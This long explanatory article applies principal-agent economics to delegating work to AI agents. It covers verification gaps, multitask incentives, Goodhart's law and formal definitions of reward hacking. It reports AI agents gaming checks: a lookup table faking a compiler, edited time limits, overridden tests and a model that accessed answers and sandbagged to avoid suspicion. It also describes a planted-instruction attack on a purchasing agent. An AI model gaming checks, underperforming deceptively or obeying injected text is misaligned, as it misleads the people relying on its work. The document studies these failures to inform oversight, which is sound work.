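# Delegating work to AI agents: the gap between what a principal wants and what it can check

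## Delegation and the gap between what is wanted and what is checked

Delegating work to an AI agent means giving a task to a software system that plans and acts over many steps, usually by writing and running code or operating other programs, and returns a finished result. Most such agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Whoever delegates the task must decide whether to accept the result, usually with the help of a check that covers only part of the work. Economists have studied the same arrangement between people since the early 1970s as the principal-agent problem, and much of the vocabulary here comes from their work.

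A developer wants a small database program that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. The developer gives an AI agent a written specification and a suite of automated tests, and will accept the program if it passes the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave this job and 29 others to coding agents of early 2026. The tests that the agent could see exercised one feature at a time, such as combining two tables (JOIN) or collecting rows into groups (GROUP BY). A second suite, which the agent never saw, used the same features together, as a real user would. One of the resulting programs passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

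This happened because the agent had written a separate routine for each feature, and the routines shared no record of which columns existed. A query would fail if it joined employees to departments, grouped the rows by a column from the joined table and then filtered the groups, because the grouping routine could not find a column that the join had brought in. Zhao and colleagues do not count this as deliberate cheating. Each piece worked on its own, and the visible tests did not require the pieces to work together.

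The developer in this example is the *principal*, the person or organisation that hands over a task and wants its result, and the AI system is the *agent*. The principal's *intent* is a database that answers ordinary queries, including the kinds nobody thought to specify. The test suite is a *check*, any procedure that scores, accepts or rejects work. Star ratings and a reviewer's quick skim are also checks. A check measures a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the intent, here the share of visible tests passed. *Coverage* is the share of important qualities that the check measures. The single-feature tests had poor coverage because they didn't test combinations of features. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combinations to the visible suite, the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9.

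A program that passes its tests and then fails as a database is a *false pass*. The broader *verification gap* is the difference between what the principal wants and what it can establish about the delivered work with the resources it is willing to use. Held-out tests narrow this gap but don't close it, because they are also a finite suite. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a program could pass both suites and still be wrong somewhere neither one covers.

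### Four sources of the gap

Sometimes the principal cannot state what it wants. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a customer-service agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares the computer scientist's problem of imperfectly specified objectives with the older legal doctrine of implied authority, which covers what an agent may do on a principal's behalf without being explicitly told to. The database job is different, because its specification did require the features to work together.

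Sometimes the principal cannot see what the agent did. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system called The AI Scientist, which ran experiments and wrote up the results. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment run faster. A table of results would look much the same either way. Passi and Singh (2026) retell the episode in *The Oversight Fallacy* and, drawing on their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguish a method from an agent's working. A method is an agreed way of doing a task, and it is the reason anyone trusts the result. An agent's working is whatever the agent happened to do, including shortcuts and substitutions that don't show in the output.

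Sometimes a principal can see all of the work but cannot judge it. A shop owner who does not program can read every line of the database's source code without learning whether joins work. A mathematician reading a long proof from a distant field has a similar but less severe problem. More logging would not help either of them. They need expertise, or a method that lets a weaker overseer judge stronger work, which researchers call *scalable oversight*.

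Finally, the principal could judge the work, but doing so is not worth the effort. This best describes the database case. The developer could have written tests of combined features, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a person who has to examine everything saves little by delegating. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, the burden of monitoring every decision would far outweigh the value of using an agent. Passi and Singh reach the same conclusion from laboratory research.

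It matters which of these problems is present, because fixing one can expose another. A complete log of an agent's actions lets the principal see what happened, but the log runs to thousands of lines, which the principal may not understand or have time to read. An automated test suite makes judging the work almost effortless, but it checks only what its tests cover.

### How a score becomes a disposition

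A check can shape an agent as well as sort its finished work. Developers train many agents partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a check scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a small example. The researchers took 1,461 programming-contest problems and turned each one's sample inputs and outputs into at most ten automated tests. They trained models for 500 steps using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The reward combined the test outcome with a score for the format of the model's reasoning.

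Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and the choices in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to 0.25. (GRPO usually also divides both numbers by the spread of the scores.) Now suppose that one passing program solves the problem, while the other only recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. The algorithm reinforces both equally, because both scored 1 and the calculation uses only the score.

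After many rounds of this training, the model tends to write the kind of program that used to score well, even on new problems. "Disposition" here means only that tendency; the model need not want a reward or represent the fact that there was one. If only sound programs can pass the checks, the same training strengthens the habit of writing sound programs. Scoring well in a way that does not serve the intent is called *reward hacking*, and training against checks that unsound programs can pass does seem to make it more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited their checks from 0.6% to 13.9%.

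### Checks in training and checks in use

A check can help train an agent or help a principal decide whether to accept its work. A check used in training shapes the agent, so a flaw in it affects every copy of the model. Accepting or rejecting finished work does not change the agent. A developer who rejects a bad database avoids that database, but the next customer gets the same agent.

That division is less clear in practice. Zhao and colleagues used existing models without training them, yet their agents repeatedly ran the visible tests and revised their code, while an outer program, the search loop, chose which version to develop further. Another task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. Partway through one run, the agent had a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line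 lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned precomputed answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search loop selected the table because it had the higher score.

A made-up case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is a false pass that outscores every honest attempt. A principal who asks once receives a false pass 1% of the time. A loop that makes fifty independent attempts and keeps the best scorer returns a false pass whenever at least one occurs, which happens with probability $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. The model is the same in both cases, but the loop's output looks like the work of a model that often cheats. Selection changes the output much as training would have changed the agent, but the effect lasts only for that job.

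User feedback can change a model permanently. A user who clicks "thumbs up" on an answer is checking the model's work during use. If the developer trains the next version to earn more of those clicks, the user's passing impression becomes part of the training reward. Training then doesn't penalize faults that users tend to overlook, and faults that make an answer more pleasing become more common.

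### Older versions of the problem

Economists were studying this problem by 1973, when Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* described an agent who chooses an act $a$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$. The payoff $w(a,\theta)$ depends on both, and the principal pays a fee $f(w)$ that depends only on the payoff. Ross observed that if the fee could depend directly on the act, the theory would lose much of its interest, because the principal could always set a fee that forced the act it preferred. When the fee depends on the payoff, a lucky agent can earn as much as one who worked well. Ross noted that monitoring the agent might be feasible in principle but would not be economically viable.

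Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, supplied the accounting. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. The *agency cost* of doing so is a sum of three things:

- monitoring, which is what the principal spends on observing the agent and also on controlling it through budgets and operating rules;
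- bonding, which is what the agent spends on guarantees that it will not harm the principal, or will compensate it for harm;
- the residual loss, which is the value that still disappears because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

Suppose the developer spends $300 worth of time testing the database, the supplier spends $50 documenting the agent's work, and the remaining bugs cost $400, for a total cost of $750. Another $200 of testing that removed $150 worth of bugs would improve the database but raise the total to $800. By this accounting, a principal should accept some bad work.

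Steven Kerr's management article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995) collects examples of incentive schemes that reward the wrong behaviour. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr's list of causes included a fascination with simple "objective" criteria and too much weight on the parts of a job that are easy to see, and both apply readily to test suites. Boettger and Greer's *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently foolish reward may be a sensible compromise. That is a fair warning against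 treating every mismatch as a mistake, but it does little to defend the insurer, which presumably had no second goal that overpayment served.

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper on British monetary policy from a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart was thinking of central banks that steered by some measure of the money supply. Banks and other institutions could respond by creating new kinds of financial asset, and the measure then lost its old connection with the economy. The version most people know, that a measure which becomes a target ceases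 to be a good measure, is shorter and more general. McIntyre (2000) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. It appeared in *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern's 1997 essay on audit in British universities.

### How an AI agent differs from an employee

The economists' models rely on the agent being a person. Harris and Raviv (1979) say that in most agency relationships the agent would prefer to work less, other things equal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, add that pay has to allocate risk as well as reward work, and that strong incentives make a cautious employee bear unwanted risk. An AI agent need not have wages at risk, a preference for leisure or a career.

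Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the agency problem can persist even when the principal and agent have no conflict of interest. In their hypothetical example, a firm's purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The loss comes from information the firm never saw and conduct it did not observe. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay cannot influence such an agent, so the remaining options are monitoring and built-in constraints.

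That holds for a firm that rents an agent, but less so for the developer that made it. The developer sets the training reward, which is in one respect stronger than pay because it changes the agent's dispositions, whereas a salary only offers an employee a bargain. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economist's assumption that an agent maximises some objective suits AI systems better than people, because developers explicitly train the systems to optimise one. This seems a reasonable modelling choice, but it is weaker as evidence about any particular agent, since high scores in training do not show what, if anything, a model pursues afterwards. *How to Count AIs* goes further and assumes that AI agents will have goals of their own and promote them unpredictably, but that assumption is not needed to explain the database failure.

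A principal can also do things with a software agent that no employer can do with an employee. It can copy the agent, run the same job ten times from an identical start, compare the results and record every command. These powers are useful but limited. Copies share their faults, so all ten may agree because they misread the specification in the same way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes traces and constraints as the new forms of monitoring and bonding, and observes that the principal sees the agent through those traces and has no direct access to its internal condition. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* holds that even observing an agent's internal states would not ensure that the principal could reliably infer its intent.

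Penalties for employees, such as the loss of a bonus or reputation, also transfer badly to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the legal scholar Kolt's argument that rewards, penalties and enforcement methods designed for human agents may not work on AI agents. An AI agent has no deposit to forfeit, but the company that supplies it can offer a warranty or restrict which files and accounts the agent can reach.

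The principal who uses an agent is often not the one who trained it. The AI developer chose the training checks months earlier, for tasks it expected customers to bring, and the customer usually cannot inspect those checks. The customer can only choose the product, write the instructions, set the permissions, and accept or reject the work. If the database developer writes an excellent test suite, it will receive better databases, but the agent's habits will still have been formed on somebody else's tests.

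## Why effort moves to the parts of a job that are measured

A check that covers only part of a job misses faults in the rest and can also help cause them. An agent has limited time and attention, so spending them on work that earns a reward leaves less for work that doesn't. This can happen even when the agent is honest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom built their 1991 model of pay around this competition for effort, and introduced it with a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Older principal-agent models could not represent this trade-off, because their agent had a single task and could only do more or less of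 it.

### The teacher's two tasks

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and thinking skills, which they don't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some of both even without a bonus, because people enjoy their work up to a point. The bonus makes the teacher put more effort into basic skills. If that leaves less attention for thinking skills, each gain in basic skills comes with some loss in thinking skills.

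Write $b$ for the value to the school of one more unit of basic skills, $h$ for the value of one more unit of thinking skills, and $k$ for the units of thinking skills that the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic skills. If the tests measure basic skills without error, the best rate is

$$\alpha = b - kh.$$

The school should pay what a unit of basic skills is worth, minus the value of the thinking skills it displaces. Suppose both are worth $10 a unit. If the tasks don't compete ($k=0$), the best rate is $10. If each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking skills ($k=0.5$), the best rate is $5, and if it displaces a full unit, the best rate is zero. The formula can give a negative rate, for example when thinking skills are worth $30 and $k$ is 0.5. But teachers could then earn money by letting scores fall, so in practice the school would pay nothing for scores. If the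 tasks help each other, $k$ is negative and the school should pay more than $10. Errors in the tests lower the best rate further if the teacher dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a job for which the best bonus is exactly zero. A builder is remodelling a house, and the client can measure punctuality but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care, that the builder's burden depends only on total hours, and that the builder would work some hours for a flat fee. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to spend every hour on punctuality, which makes the job worthless to the client. Under a flat fee, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and so will follow the client's instructions. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so the lack of an income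 to worry about doesn't rule out the same result for an AI agent.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, also shows that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent is not risk-averse. How far short depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Holmström (2018), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a simple version in which an agent can raise its score either by useful work or by an activity that adds nothing, such as padding a report.

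In a made-up example, a unit of useful work is worth 1 to the principal and a unit of padding is worth nothing, but each adds one point to the agent's score. Producing $x$ units of either costs the agent $x^2/2$. At a rate of $\alpha$ per point, the agent supplies $\alpha$ units of useful work and $\alpha$ units of padding. The work is worth $\alpha$, the total cost is $\alpha^2$, and the surplus $\alpha-\alpha^2$ is greatest at a rate of 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At the full rate of 1 the surplus is zero, because the cost of the padding cancels the net gain from the useful work. If padding were impossible, the full rate would be best and would give a surplus of 0.5.

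Besides weaker incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting the job between two agents. One does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other does the rest with weak ones. This works only for tasks that separate cleanly. It would not have helped with the database in the previous section, where the problem was that the routines didn't work well together.

### From pay to training rewards

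Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this reasoning to AI. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They find similar gaps in the reward functions that designers write for AI systems. Designers overlook a circumstance, decide that covering it would cost too much, or don't know how to turn it into something a system can learn. They also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to revise the reward later.

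An AI system receives the reward function that its designer managed to write, and any difference between that function and what the designer intended has much the same effect as a conflict of interest between an employer and an employee. This can happen even though the designer gives the system its goal, which in principle should prevent such a conflict. An employee, by contrast, arrives with their own interests, which is why some object to the analogy.

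Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. It's fairly easy to reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, they suggest that the designer may need to reward speed less than its value would justify, or leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. As with the builder's flat fee, the designer could also leave a quality unrewarded and rely on the system's existing habits, but this only makes sense if the system has such habits.

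### Wang and Huang's proposition

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the argument into a proposition about AI agents. A piece of work has $N$ qualities, and the principal gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$. The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among them. Effort on a quality improves that quality alone, with diminishing returns. The check rewards $K$ of the qualities, fewer than $N$, with weights $r_i$. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these effective weights:

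$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the check rewards quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the score drives. The rest follows the principal's own weights. By Proposition 1, unrewarded qualities get less effort than the principal would choose, so the work is worth less than it could have been.

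The proof starts from the division of effort that is best for the principal. At that division, one more unit of effort is worth the same to the principal whichever quality receives it, since otherwise a different division would be better. The agent discounts every unrewarded quality to $(1-\lambda)$ of its value and every rewarded quality by less than that, because the score adds something back. The agent therefore gains by moving some effort to the rewarded qualities, until diminishing returns cancel the difference. Every unrewarded quality loses some effort. If one kept all of its effort, the rewarded qualities would each have to receive more than before, and the total would exceed the budget. Diminishing returns also mean that only one division is best for the principal, so the agent's must be worse for the principal.

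Suppose a principal cares equally about a program's speed and its readability, but the reward depends only on speed. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, total effort is 1, and the principal's weights and the reward weight are all 1. The effective weight of speed is then 1 for any $\lambda$, and the effective weight of readability is $1-\lambda$. Because each quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

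| Share driven by the score ($\lambda$) | Effort on speed | Effort on readability | Measured score | Value to the principal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 1.414 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.743 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.894 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.095 | 23% |

At $\lambda=0.5$ the agent stops adding effort to speed at 0.8, where a little more effort would add speed at a rate of 0.56 or readability at a rate of 1.12. The agent counts readability at half, so the two are worth the same to it. A principal who watched only the score would see it improve with each row of the table.

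Wang and Huang define a *distortion index*, $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, for each quality. They suggest computing it before a system is deployed, by calculating how an automated scorer's output changes with each quality and asking experts or users how much each quality matters. For instance, if human raters cannot tell an uncomfortable correct answer from a pleasing wrong one, the score will overweight user satisfaction, and the system will probably flatter its users.

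The index seems useful for ranking qualities, but Wang and Huang are wrong to also treat 1 as a dividing line, with too much effort above it and too little below. In the table, speed has an index of exactly 1 and gets too much effort at every $\lambda$ above zero. If the reward weight on speed falls to 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its index falls to 0.8, yet speed still receives 72% of the effort, against a best share of 50%. All the qualities draw on one budget, so whether one gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The index also can't be computed for a quality that was never listed.

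### Which premises carry the weight

Wang and Huang's axiom about checks is that a check reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, but their proof also needs some qualities to have no effect on the score at all. A single overall grade that rose equally with speed and readability would satisfy the axiom, yet it would give the agent exactly the principal's weights, so no distortion would arise at any $\lambda$. Wang and Huang reject this idea, arguing that one number can steer an agent in only one direction, but in their model one direction is enough if it is the right one. The practical difficulty is finding a judge whose grade responds to readability as much as it should.

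The proposition also assumes that $\lambda$ is above zero. If an agent fully took on the principal's goals, $\lambda$ would be zero and the distortion would disappear, however poor the check. Wang and Huang defend their assumption by arguing that training could not improve an agent that ignored evaluation. That seems right during training, but the score may not drive the agent afterwards, because training might have given it the right habits. Wang and Huang also treat $\lambda$ as something to measure, by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, which is a better basis than the axiom.

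But getting to zero would be hard, because the agent would have to know the principal's weights, including the ones nobody wrote down. With human agents, economists' standard solution is to sell them the business so that they keep whatever it earns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see giving an AI system the principal's true objective as the equivalent. They suggest, for example, that a system which labels photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for advertising revenue or the size of the network, and penalized for bad publicity. But revenue and publicity are also proxies, so adding them improves coverage without reducing $\lambda$.

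Their other suggestion is more directly about $\lambda$. They imagine a robot that is rewarded for each box it carries across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person under the same contract would walk around the vase, because custom and law add unwritten terms to every contract and people know roughly what those terms are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult these outside norms. They had in mind agents guided only by a reward function. An agent built on a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and may well avoid the vase without being told to. But the reinforcement learning described in the previous section uses only the score, so concern for the vase has to come from somewhere else and survive that training.

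An imperfect agent may be good enough. In the example, the loss at $\lambda=0.1$ is about a seventh of one percent, and when $\lambda$ is small, halving $\lambda$ cuts the loss to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

### When measured effort spills over

In Wang and Huang's main model, effort on one quality does nothing for any other. In practice, the same effort often improves more than one quality. Simplifying a program, for instance, can make it both faster and easier to read. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers reduce the distortion, but their claim that only a perfect correlation can remove it is too strong. Suppose a unit of effort on speed also improves readability as much as a fifth of a unit spent directly on readability. At $\lambda=0.9$ the loss falls from 23% to 3.5%. If the fraction is a half, the principal would choose to put all the effort into speed, which is what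 the agent does. The loss is then zero, even though readability still depends partly on effort spent directly on it.

Experiments in schools have found both displacement and spillover. In *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives*, Fryer and Holden (2013) randomised fifty low-performing schools in Houston and paid pupils, parents and teachers in half of them for progress in mathematics. Pupils in the paid schools scored 0.081 standard deviations higher in mathematics than pupils in the others, and 0.077 lower in reading, which earned no reward. Both effects are small (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread).

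The average effects conceal differences by starting score. Pupils who started with high scores gained 0.228 standard deviations in mathematics and lost nothing in reading. Those who started with low scores completed more of the paid exercises but gained nothing in mathematics and fell 0.165 standard deviations behind in reading. Two years after the payments stopped, they were still 0.219 behind. A model with one pool of effort explains why the low scorers fell behind in reading, but not why they gained nothing in mathematics. Fryer and Holden suggest that working harder at mathematics may have taught some pupils that they were worse at it than they had thought, which discouraged them.

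Rewarding one part of a job can also improve the parts that carry no reward. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that when teachers in India received bonuses for test scores, pupils also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. Their scores rose on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, which suggests that they had learned more and not just practised for the test. The bonuses may have persuaded teachers to teach more, and a child who reads better will also find textbooks in other subjects easier.

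A third experiment, in Pakistan, compared paying teachers based on test scores with paying them based on a manager's judgement (Andrabi and Brown, 2022, *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*). Another version of the study, *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, reports that both schemes raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. But pay based on test scores harmed pupils' social and emotional development, and Andrabi and Brown found that it also lowered the quality of teaching. The manager's judgement, a broader but vaguer check, therefore raised test scores as much and did less harm to what the tests didn't measure. None of these experiments involved AI agents, and the size of the effects in schools can't be used to predict their size in software. The experiments do suggest that whether rewarding measured work helps or harms unmeasured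 work depends on the job.

### More effort, and what the reward adds

A larger budget of effort, such as more computing time, does raise the neglected quality in Wang and Huang's model. As returns from the rewarded qualities diminish, some of the extra effort goes to the others. In the example with $\lambda=0.9$, readability always receives about 1% of the effort, so it would take around fifty times the original budget to reach the readability that an even split gives with a budget of 1. The total value of the work recovers much sooner, at about 1.7 times the original budget, because the extra speed makes up for the poor readability. (Wang and Huang conjecture that greater capability also weakens the check, but this calculation holds the check fixed.)

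Because the budget is fixed, the reward only moves effort around and never makes the agent work more or better. The best policy in the example would therefore be to reward nothing and let the agent follow the weights it shares with the principal. In practice, developers use rewards because training with them makes models better at the work, much as the school offered a bonus to get more teaching. Proposition 1 compares the agent with an ideal one, but a principal usually wants to know whether training on an incomplete check was better than the alternatives. At $\lambda=0.9$, the distorted agent still delivers more value than a perfectly balanced agent with half its effort.

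The proposition also has an exception when the principal itself would put no resources into an unrewarded quality because the returns are too low. In that case, the agent's neglect of the quality does the principal no harm.

### How large the loss can be

So a loss can be "inevitable" and still be only a tenth of one percent. Its size depends on $\lambda$ and on coverage, the share of qualities that the check rewards. In a version of the example with any number of equally valued qualities, as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the agent cares about almost nothing but the score, the work keeps a fraction of its best possible value equal to the square root of the coverage. A check that rewards nine qualities out of ten leads to a loss of about 5%, and one that rewards one in ten leads to a loss of 68%. The loss can't exceed 100%, because a quality that gets no effort stays at zero rather than becoming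 negative.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing together. The agent keeps increasing the proxy, and takes resources from the omitted attributes whenever this helps it do so.

They prove that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. If both conditions hold and the agent pushes the proxy as far as it will go, every incomplete proxy eventually lowers the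 principal's utility below any given level.

A made-up example shows both conditions. A system that recommends videos affects revenue $x$ and users' well-being $y$, each measured from a neutral level of zero. They compete for the same space on the screen, so $x+y$ cannot exceed 0. The designer's utility is $U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$, so each further gain in revenue or well-being adds less utility, and each further drop takes away more. The system starts with low revenue and high well-being, at $x=-1$ and $y=1$, where utility is about $-3.1$. Rewarding revenue alone helps at first, raising utility to $-2$ when both reach zero. If the system continues to $x=5$ and $y=-5$, utility falls to about $-148$, and it can keep falling without limit. If something prevented well-being from falling below $-2$, utility would stop falling at about $-7.5$.

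Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is milder than their theorem. It has four attributes of equal value (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer's best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement drives the other two to zero and reaches a total of 14.1, a loss of 29%. The loss goes no further because, with squares, pushing an attribute below zero takes resources.

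Much delegated work resembles the bounded case. Unreadable code, for example, does only limited harm. The unbounded case becomes more relevant when an agent can lose things such as money, customer goodwill or the only copy of some data. A real business's losses are still limited, but they may far exceed the value of the task.

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But they point out that the list of omitted attributes is long and mostly unknown. The other remedy is for the principal to update the proxy at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement until the most valuable omitted attribute would add as much utility for the same resources as the ones in the proxy.

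In the video example, the designer would reward revenue until it reached zero and then stop. The guarantee requires that the agent never waste resources, that the principal can always change the proxy or switch the agent off, and that the agent move slowly compared with the time between updates. An agent that shifts five units before anyone checks will already have lowered utility from $-3.1$ to about $-55$. The designer must also know the level of well-being at each update, but well-being was probably left out of the proxy because it is hard to measure.

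## When an agent aims at the check itself

An agent that neglects one quality usually delivers more of another, so the principal still gets something useful. By contrast, the lookup table that replaced a C compiler scored well but was useless. An agent can also alter the tests, or write a report that makes bad work look good. All of these end in a false pass, and so does an honest mistake that no test catches. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Extra tests, for example, help against neglect but not against an agent that can edit the tests.

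### Five causes of a false pass

Suppose a firm asks an agent to write a program that calculates holiday pay. The program passes twenty tests, a manager finds the agent's report convincing, and the firm accepts the work. Later the program turns out to be badly wrong.

| Cause | What the agent did | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Misread the rule for part-time staff, whom no test covered | Early drafts contain similar faults in tested and untested parts alike |
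| Neglect of unmeasured qualities | Worked hard on the tested calculations and left the rest rough | Faults cluster where no test looks, and move when the firm changes the tests |
| Exploiting a loophole | Wrote a program that recognises the twenty test cases and returns stored answers | The tests are intact, but the program fails when someone changes their inputs |
| Tampering with the check | Changed the tests so that they always report success | The tests differ from the firm's own copy, and the program fails on that copy |
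| Misleading the judge | Reported tests on part-time staff that it never ran | The log contradicts the report, and a judge with more time rejects the work |

These signs are easier to read over many jobs than in a single one. One bug that the tests don't cover looks much the same whether the agent misread a rule or hardly looked at the rule. The term "reward hacking" usually refers to exploiting loopholes, tampering with the check and misleading the judge.

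None of these labels requires a motive. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a boat in a racing game that exploited a loophole in the scoring by circling to collect power-ups and never finishing the race. A robotic claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball instead of grabbing it. The claw presumably had no notion of an observer, and training had reinforced movements that looked like a grasp.

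Some recent cases look more deliberate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the score from gaps in the environment that let an agent bypass the challenge. Designers fix a flawed score by changing what they reward, and fix gaps in the environment by repairing bugs or adding constraints. The line between these causes is fuzzy because the score and the environment define the task together.

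*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic game in which they had to write an expression that reached a target using each given number once. The models could edit both the file that held the problem and the file that held the test. An honest wrong answer fails this test, so any false pass must come from an altered file. Nearly all of one model's cheating consisted of overriding the test. Another model left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. Whether changing the target counts as tampering or as exploiting a loophole, the remedy is to keep the agent from writing to the files that define success.

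A model's written reasoning can help show whether it understood what it was doing. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Another way to find out is to tell the agent plainly what the principal wants. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model hacked one task in 80% of attempts. Four added requests, including "Please do not cheat", left the rate between 70% and 95%. If the model had misunderstood the task, those requests should have helped more.

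### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. Let $J_1$ use the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if that set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

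$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

So a proxy is hackable if moving from one available policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most 1, which is not enough to reverse a difference of a whole room.

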